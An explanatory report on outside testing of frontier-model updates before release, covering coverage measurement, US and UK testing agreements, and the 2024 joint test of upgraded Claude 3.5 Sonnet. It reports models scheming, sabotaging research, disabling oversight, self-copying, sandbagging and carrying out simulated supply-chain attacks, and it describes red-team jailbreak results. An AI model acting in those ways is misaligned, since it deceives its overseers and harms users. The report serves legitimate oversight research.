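# Outside testing of incremental updates to frontier AI models before release

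## Incremental updates, outside testers and how coverage is measured

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually keep changing a model after they release it. They train it further, give it new tools or adjust its filters, then offer the result as a new version or under the old name. Any such changed version of a released model is an incremental update. Many updates have point numbers. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. Some updates go through pre-deployment testing, in which an outside tester gets temporary access to the new version before release and looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Companies release other updates without this testing. An outside tester is a government institute or independent organisation that did not develop the model.

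The amount of outside testing is hard to state because it depends on what counts as an update and what counts as a test.

### What can change after a release

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Customers normally use the weights as part of a system that also includes standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, a limit on how long the model may reason before it answers, and filters that screen questions and answers. An update can change the weights, other parts of the system, or both.

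Further training changes a model's weights, whether it slightly adjusts tone or involves months of programming tasks. Training for one purpose can also change the model's behaviour in other areas. Test results for the old weights are therefore some evidence about the new ones, but it is usually unclear how much.

A point release is an update that the developer names or numbers, and it usually involves further training. The number is a commercial choice and a poor guide to the size of the change. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, despite the small step in number from GPT-5.2, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which includes a running list of the organisation's tests. Its near-perfect scores beat the human baselines. GPT-5.4 followed one month later, with rates of covert deception and sabotage comparable to its predecessors'.

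Developers can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. OpenAI had announced that update, but when a developer makes no announcement, an outsider who notices different behaviour cannot easily tell whether the weights have changed or only the instructions given to the model.

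New tools and more reasoning time can matter a good deal even though they don't change a model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding, the software that prompts a model and carries out its actions, can significantly affect performance when the model itself is unchanged. This is presumably why Apollo's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included runs with compaction, a technique that condenses earlier work so that a model can continue a task too long to fit in its context window.

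Safeguards can be in the model's weights or in the system around it. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights. A classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous questions or answers, is part of the surrounding system. Loosening a classifier doesn't change what the model knows, but it lets users get more of that knowledge.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, identify what users do with the system as another source of change, one that no developer fully controls. They warn that a sound audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

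### The outside testers

The US government's tester is a small centre inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the new name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

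CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

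That British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading systems before and after launch, looking for weaknesses in safeguards, among other things, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill has looked less certain since September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the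 institute its new models to test.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. UK AISI is one of its donors. Its tests of updates include a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and it published a summary of that evaluation in September 2026.

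Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in 2026. According to its *About Apollo*, it also offers a monitoring tool for coding agents.

Developers also use more specialized testers. Irregular, a security company called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests models' hacking ability, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

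### What they test for, and what the developer already knows

In a cyber test, the tester gives the model software or a practice network and checks whether it can find and exploit flaws. Biological and chemical tests measure how much the model could help someone trying to make a weapon. Refusals can hide what the model can do in both kinds of test, so testers often want a safeguard-reduced version, with refusals or filters weakened or removed. To test the safeguards themselves, they need the full system that customers will get, which they then try to bypass.

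Autonomy tests measure how far a model gets without help on long tasks, up to and including AI research. UK AISI also examines whether models could copy themselves or evade control.

Tests for deception work differently because they measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In 2024, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 by placing it in situations where its assigned goal conflicted with its surroundings, then watching whether it switched off oversight, tried to copy itself elsewhere, manipulated data, or later denied what it had done. A related concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. UK AISI also runs behavioural tests. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

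Developers test for most of these things themselves, and with large advantages. They can examine a model throughout its training and they know what went into it. An outside tester's view depends on the access it negotiates, and Charnock and colleagues sort that access into three depths:

- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
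- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model on its own data.
- White-box access opens the internals fully and lets the tester set the objective of any further training.

Under this scheme, a tester who can only query a model has black-box access, even if the model's safeguards have been reduced. Black-box testing can therefore be fairly thorough, and two testers who both report black-box access may have worked with quite different versions of a model.

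Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers are useful even when they see less than the developer does, because they bring different methods, can expose blind spots or badly set danger thresholds, and make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Some developers have reported results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be after a successful attack on those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe testing without outsiders as companies checking their own homework.

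This independence has limits, however. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance gave METR some information, but much less than seeing the results would have. An outside test is best read as a second opinion from someone who has had less time to examine the model.

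### Coverage

Coverage is the share of releases that outside testers examined before launch. The percentage is nearly useless unless readers also know which releases were counted and, for each one, who tested it, which build they used, how long they had, which risks they examined, and whether anyone published the results before launch.

The build is the easiest of these to overlook. A build is one exact version of the weights, settings and safeguards, and developers often keep working on a model while testers examine it. Apollo's list is unusually helpful because many entries describe what Apollo received. For GPT-5.4, it was a near-final checkpoint, a saved copy from late in development. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, it was an early snapshot, and Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any frontier model it had previously studied. That result was alarming, but Apollo's test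 could not show how far it applied to the model Anthropic released.

Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. But a longer access window, the period in which a tester can use the model before release, has to open earlier, which gives the developer more time to change the model before launch. The tested build may then be too different from the released one.

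CAISI, METR and Apollo each look at different dangers, so knowing who tested a release helps show which risks were covered. A release that Apollo has examined for deception may have had no outside test for biological misuse. Access also doesn't guarantee a finding. Apollo received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 but declined to give any formal assessment of it, so counting that release as tested would probably overstate its coverage.

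A count of outside tests based on public documents gives only a minimum, because results may be published late or never. Apollo's findings generally appear in the developer's system card, which reports on a model's abilities, risks and tests. Its findings on GPT-4o came out in August 2024, three months after OpenAI launched the model. CAISI no longer publishes, so some government tests may never become public.

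### Ten invented releases

Suppose a developer has already released a model called Model 7. Over the next year it makes ten updates.

| Update | What changed | Weights | Outside test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Further training | Changed | Cyber and deception; near-final build |
| 7.1 Code | Extra training on programming | Changed | None |
| 7.1, same name | Unannounced further training | Changed | None |
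| 7.2 | Further training | Changed | Deception only; early build |
| 7.2, same name | Web browser added | Same | None |
| 7.2, same name | More reasoning time | Same | None |
| 7.3 | Further training | Changed | Cyber, biology and deception; final build |
| 7.3, same name | Filter loosened | Same | None |
| 7.3, same name | Unannounced further training | Changed | None |
| 7.4 | Further training | Changed | None |

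Outside testers examined three of the ten. The developer could truthfully advertise 75% coverage, and a critic could just as truthfully answer with 10%.

| Releases in the denominator | Number | Any outside test | Outside test for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main numbered releases (7.1 to 7.4) | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| All named releases | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| All changes to the weights | 7 | 43% | 14% |
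| All updates | 10 | 30% | 10% |

If only tests of a final or near-final build count, 7.2 no longer qualifies either. The upper figure for any outside test then falls from 75% to 50%, and the lower figure falls from 30% to 20%.

None of the four denominators is simply right. Counting all ten updates gives a loosened filter the same weight as a new round of training, and a developer could fairly object that a small fix does not need weeks of outside work. Counting only the main version numbers lets the developer shrink the denominator by not renaming updates, and it leaves out the browser, which might add more risk than the training behind 7.2 did. Also, only the developer knows how many unannounced changes it has made. Outsiders can count named releases with some confidence, but very little else. A coverage figure based on named releases will therefore overstate the share of all changes that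 anyone outside the company has examined, unless developers are also quietly sending their unnamed updates to testers.

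## How voluntary agreements bring an update to a government tester

In both the United States and Britain, the developer decides whether a government tester sees an update, named or unnamed. The leading companies have agreements with both governments and have sent them many models, but no public term requires a company to submit any particular release. The American agreements have not been published and may contain firmer promises, but a binding duty is unlikely because both officials and companies call the arrangements voluntary.

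### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not define "major", which leaves unclear whether the agreements cover incremental updates. A company could reasonably call GPT-5 major and GPT-5.1 minor, and outsiders would have no published definition to check that against. A company that withheld a model from the institute would face no penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the agreements with a California bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, that carried penalties.

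The fullest public summary of the terms is a slide from a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026). It lists what a memorandum gives the centre:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment
- confidential sharing of test results, to improve the company's safeguards and the methods of evaluation
- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that staff can try to jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards) and look for security flaws.

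The slide specifies no minimum access window and no rule for which releases qualify. It also seems to list three memoranda with frontier developers, one more than the two announced in 2024.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The changes are not public, and it's unclear whether the updated memoranda keep the phrase "major new models".

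The provision for tests after release matters for updates because it lets the centre examine a version it missed, or a change the developer made without renaming the model, although customers will already be using the updated model.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had already removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or any controls that might follow from a bad result. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not release the document, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

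### The British agreements

Britain has been more open about its general agreements with developers, but these contain little about testing. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and UK AISI continue their research on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser, since cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute.

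Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. But the memorandum does not specify that this access comes before release or covers each update. All three documents are voluntary and not legally binding.

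The testing itself relies on other agreements, which the government has not published. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that voluntary agreements give the institute models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before deployment. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told him that the institute had this access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. A month earlier, Narayan had told MPs that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently produced, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

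That is broad access, but "core", much like "major" in the American announcement, could exclude smaller updates. The minister's statement could therefore be accurate even if several point releases went out untested. If OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their new models, as reports in September 2026 suggested they might, they will not breach their published memoranda.

### Getting the update to the tester

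The process starts when someone at the company decides that a release is worth submitting. If nobody does, the release goes ahead. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti suggested to Narayan that Britain has no real prior approval regime for AI, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while UK AISI works with developers beforehand. When asked in July whether Britain could prevent a release, he said, "We cannot stop those models".

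A company that wants a test has to tell the tester what is coming and when. No public term of the agreements sets a notice period. Without notice, the tester learns of the update from the launch announcement, and late notice leaves little time for testing. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the Business and Trade Committee, complained in July that the institute had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a short testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

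Outsiders often can't find out which models a company has submitted. After Google DeepMind gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

The developer also chooses which version of the model the tester receives. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but that wording leaves it unclear how often they don't.

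Tests of the safeguards depend on the developer supplying the final version in time. Maynard told the committee that UK AISI could not verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration.

### Running the tests

Once the tester has a model, it chooses which tests to run, within the limits of its access. According to NIST's March slides, the American centre runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, as well as national security tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities. It also tries to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material they read. Separate agreements with organisations such as METR, SecureBio and RAND help it obtain private benchmarks.

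For expertise that a small standards office lacks, the centre relies on other parts of government. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it also chairs. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
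- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop test methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers. Their areas of work include nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

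The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is useful when the right answer to a test question is secret. For instance, a tester who asks a model about nuclear weapons design needs someone with clearance to judge whether the reply is correct, and a secure place to keep the question and the reply. But a classified result is of little use to anyone without clearance, which presumably includes many of the developer's own staff. NIST does not say how many models have been tested this way.

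None of these arrangements lets the government force the developer to cooperate. If a company stops answering questions or doesn't fix a broken connection, the testers have to work with the information and access they still have.

### Who receives the results

The tester gives its findings to the developer in confidence. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, a memorandum between the two institutes, lets them exchange information only as national laws and their contracts allow. Neither the public nor a company that sends a build to one institute can be sure that the other institute will see the results.

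The developer then decides whether to fix a flaw, delay the launch or carry on. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The government has other ways to intervene, including the classified assessments of cyber ability under Executive Order 14409, but these don't come from the centre's testing agreements.

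Very little of the American work is made public. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That figure doesn't measure coverage, because it combines tests done before and after release, one model may account for several evaluations, and NIST doesn't list the evaluations.

Most of the centre's known public reports concern Chinese models. In a letter to the White House, US senator Budd (2026) cited two on DeepSeek's models, from September 2025 and May 2026. The centre later published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, a preliminary one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The centre didn't need the developers' permission to test these open-weight models, since anyone can download them. A 2024 joint US–UK report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the few about an American company's model.

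By June 2026, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still released reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after that. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. Former officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings.

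British practice is somewhat better documented, mainly because UK AISI's results often appear in developers' system cards. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed confidential. The British totals are no more helpful than the American one. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. Six months later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same figure.

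### Repeated tests of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

The agreements have sometimes led to much closer work than their wording suggests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations with the two institutes grew over a year into continuing access. The work focused mainly on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to spot and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and its point release, Opus 4.1, before deployment, and continued testing after release.

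Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected versions to ones with every safeguard in place. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They also received details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

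Some of the testers' findings led to simple patches. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. A team with no experience of earlier versions would probably struggle to find such flaws in a few days. Anthropic says sustained collaboration uncovers more complex flaws than single evaluations do.

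OpenAI reports a similar experience in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. It filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. It found two new flaws and combined them with an agent hijacking attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which is a fairly good argument for continuing testers' access after launch.

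These accounts come mainly from the companies whose products were tested. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a short NIST notice endorse them but add no detailed results. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions the testers saw, how long each round lasted or which flaws remained at launch. Its account also mostly covers the filters. If a classifier holds up on both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, that is good evidence about the classifier, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the newer model would be if someone got past it.

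## The 2024 US–UK test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as it was then called, and its British counterpart both tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. On 19 November they published a joint technical report with the tasks, scores and margins of error. It remains the fullest public account of governments testing an incremental update. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two had never before shared results from parallel tests of one model. The design of the test is still instructive, although the models and their scores are long out of date.

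### Two models with one name

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, UK AISI tested a near-final version before that release and shared its results with US AISI, and METR took an initial look at the model's autonomy. The addendum includes none of UK AISI's results.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had only shallow access. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal, and the post reasoned that the company would have mentioned any deeper access. This inference is plausible, but it relies on what Anthropic didn't say. If it is right, refusals may have hidden some of the model's abilities from UK AISI.

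The October version kept the name, price and speed of the June one, and its training data also ended in April 2024. Programmers could tell the two apart by the date in the model's full identifier. Yet the changes were large. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) led with "computer use", the ability to read screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, the new model succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22% when allowed more steps, while people succeeded about 72% of the time. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%.

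Anthropic gave less prominence to a change in refusals. In one of its tests, the upgraded model refused 89.2% of toxic requests, down from 96.4%, and mistakenly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. Outside testers therefore had both the model's greater capability and its somewhat greater compliance to check.

Anthropic's policy didn't require its full set of safety tests for either version. The company still ran a range of tests and brought in UK AISI and METR both times, adding US AISI for the October version. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test a later update, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release.

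### How the institutes ran the tests

The institutes tested the upgraded model in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpretation. They compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but did not run every test on every model.

In most tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a Python interpreter. The model replied with reasoning and a command, and the software ran the command in an isolated environment and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

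Staff first ran practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and tools, then ran the full set. US AISI and UK AISI tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets. OpenAI's models might have done better with tools built for them, so the comparisons with those models are less reliable. The comparison between the two Sonnets, which matters most for an update, should be fairer as a result of the tuning.

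When an attacker could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the institutes often counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Their published error margins are one standard error and mostly reflect the choice of tasks. For example, a different set of 40 hacking challenges might have produced a noticeably different score.

### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It ran five of the eight categories, 1,166 questions in all:

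- 600 on DNA and protein sequences
- 244 on tables in research papers
- 181 on figures in research papers
- 108 on laboratory protocols
- 33 on molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA.

The human baseline for LAB-Bench came from PhD-level experts, who could use software for the sequence and cloning questions. US AISI therefore gave the models a Python environment with biology packages for those two categories. It also required the models to answer every question, and scored the experts' abstentions at the success rate of a random guess.

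The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. US AISI found that the good result on sequences depended on the tools, since the model scored well below the experts without them. The tools made no clear difference on cloning. US AISI showed the scores in charts with error bars and gave no exact numbers in its text.

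These questions concern ordinary research skills, which someone making a weapon would also need. None were directly about biological weapons. US AISI suggested that studies of people doing laboratory work with the model's help would be better evidence of its real effect. UK AISI also tested biology but withheld all its biology findings without giving a reason. The subject's sensitivity is an obvious possible reason.

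### Cyber

UK AISI gave the model 47 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Fifteen came from a public competition. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. UK AISI's reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. The ratings included "technical non-expert", meaning someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years in the profession.

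The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks within ten attempts. GPT-4o solved 52% of the non-expert tasks and none of the apprentice tasks. Three tasks at the next level or above were not solved by any model. UK AISI did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, or knowledge of critical infrastructure.

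Its staff also worked with the upgraded Sonnet on three tasks it had failed alone, to find out how much help it needed. On the hardest, the model consistently found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the third, even with hints. On another, it couldn't write a working attack even after a tester gave it the right strategy and part of the code. On the last, it made a correct plan but failed to carry it out. These sessions are probably better evidence than the pass rates of what a novice could have done with the model, because a real attacker would also step in when it got stuck.

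US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from four professional-level competitions. It gave each model ten attempts per challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. Halving the message limit would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so US AISI thought longer attempts might help only modestly.

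### Software and AI development

US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model's quality or speed. One task was to train a classifier to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. US AISI set the starting solution at 0% and the best human result at 100%. On that scale, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% (standard error 7 points) and GPT-4o averaged 23% (standard error 6 points).

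UK AISI used groups of related tasks, just over half of which it had adapted from METR's. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software engineering tasks, averaged across the groups, and in 47% of attempts at general reasoning tasks, such as finding information in documents or interpreting data. GPT-4o scored 48% and 35%, respectively. On machine learning tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 5%, succeeding a few times at debugging a faulty training run but never at writing an efficient program to remove duplicates from a dataset.

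When UK AISI staff read the model's attempts at that last task, they found that it tried a wider range of solutions than the other models but never tested its programs on a small sample first. UK AISI also disclosed that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

### Safeguards

Here the testers asked for things the model was supposed to refuse. US AISI took its requests from HarmBench, a public collection, using the categories for cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activity. It then tried four jailbreaks with little or no modification. Its grading system scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

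Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers got the lowest score. Under each of the four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5. The grader was an unreleased version of the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. US AISI adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores roughly matched staff scores for 50 sample answers. Staff had scored those answers by intuition, without a written standard, so the exact averages don't mean very much.

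UK AISI ran an attack it had developed against the June Sonnet. On its first try against the new version, the attack got answers to 77.8% of the HarmBench requests and 71.8% of a private set of questions about crime. Within five tries, those figures rose to 97.8% and 85.3%. UK AISI also checked whether the attack made the model less capable, as some jailbreaks do. The attack barely changed the model's score on graduate-level science questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it.

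The model was no safer as an agent. UK AISI gave it malicious tasks, such as fraud, that required several tools. The tools were simulated to prevent real harm. A simple template raised the share of tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, which was also true of other companies' models at the time.

### What had changed since June

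Most of those findings cover only the new model. Judging the update also requires the June version's scores on the same tests, and US AISI and UK AISI published enough of those scores for a fairly direct comparison.

| Test | Institute | June version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, average success per attempt (40 challenges) | US AISI | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 26.5% ± 6.6 |
| Non-expert hacking, solved within ten attempts (29 tasks) | UK AISI | 82% | 90% |
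| Apprentice hacking, solved within ten attempts (14 tasks) | UK AISI | 29% | 36% |
| Machine-learning engineering, average score (9 tasks) | US AISI | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 57.3% ± 7.3 |
| Software engineering, success rate | UK AISI | 64% | 66% |
| General reasoning, success rate | UK AISI | 29% | 47% |
| HarmBench requests answered under UK AISI's older attack, first try | UK AISI | 98.7% | 77.8% |

The October version scored higher on every test of ability in the table, but mostly by small margins. The gain on apprentice hacking tasks was one task out of 14. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement in machine-learning engineering, and its Cybench difference was smaller than the measurement error. UK AISI found a larger gain on easier tasks that involved exploiting a known type of flaw, where the success rate rose from 59% to 82%, but there were only 17 of these tasks. For biology,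 NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the new model's performance as comparable to that of the other models, including the June version.

The general reasoning score is the exception, but it is less reliable than it looks. UK AISI averaged six groups of tasks equally, and about half the gain came from one group of four tasks, which involved working out whether various activities were profitable. The June version succeeded in 30% of its attempts at those tasks and the October version in 87%.

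The institutes ran both versions of Sonnet again as comparison models in their test of OpenAI's o1, published a month later. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the June version 63% on the profitability tasks, about double its earlier score. On machine-learning engineering, the October version fell from 57% to 49% and the June version from 46% to 30%, even though US AISI now allowed more messages per attempt. On one task, speeding up a language model, the June version fell from 47% to 3%. US AISI had changed the limits on the agents and the number of attempts, so the second test wasn't an exact repeat of the first. The October version still scored higher both times, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the set-up.

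Refusals are harder to compare. The older attack worked less often on the October version at the first try, which might mean that Anthropic had strengthened the model. But UK AISI had tuned that attack on the June version, and it warned that a tuned attack can work less well on another model even if that model is no more robust. Two public attacks gave opposite results. One got first-try answers from the October version 36% of the time, up from 25% for the June version, while the other succeeded within 20 tries on 19% of requests, down from 53%. UK AISI could establish little more than that attackers could use old methods on the new version without altering them. It was able to reach this useful finding quickly because it already had an attack from its work on the June version.

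### What the test could show

The results are decent evidence that the update did not greatly improve the model's hacking ability. Two institutes used different challenges, with agents they had tuned for these models, and both found small differences. Like most short tests, the suites were too small to rule out a moderate gain. They may also have missed some of the improvement in programming, since the model's score rose by 2 points on UK AISI's software engineering tests but by almost 16 on SWE-bench, as measured by Anthropic.

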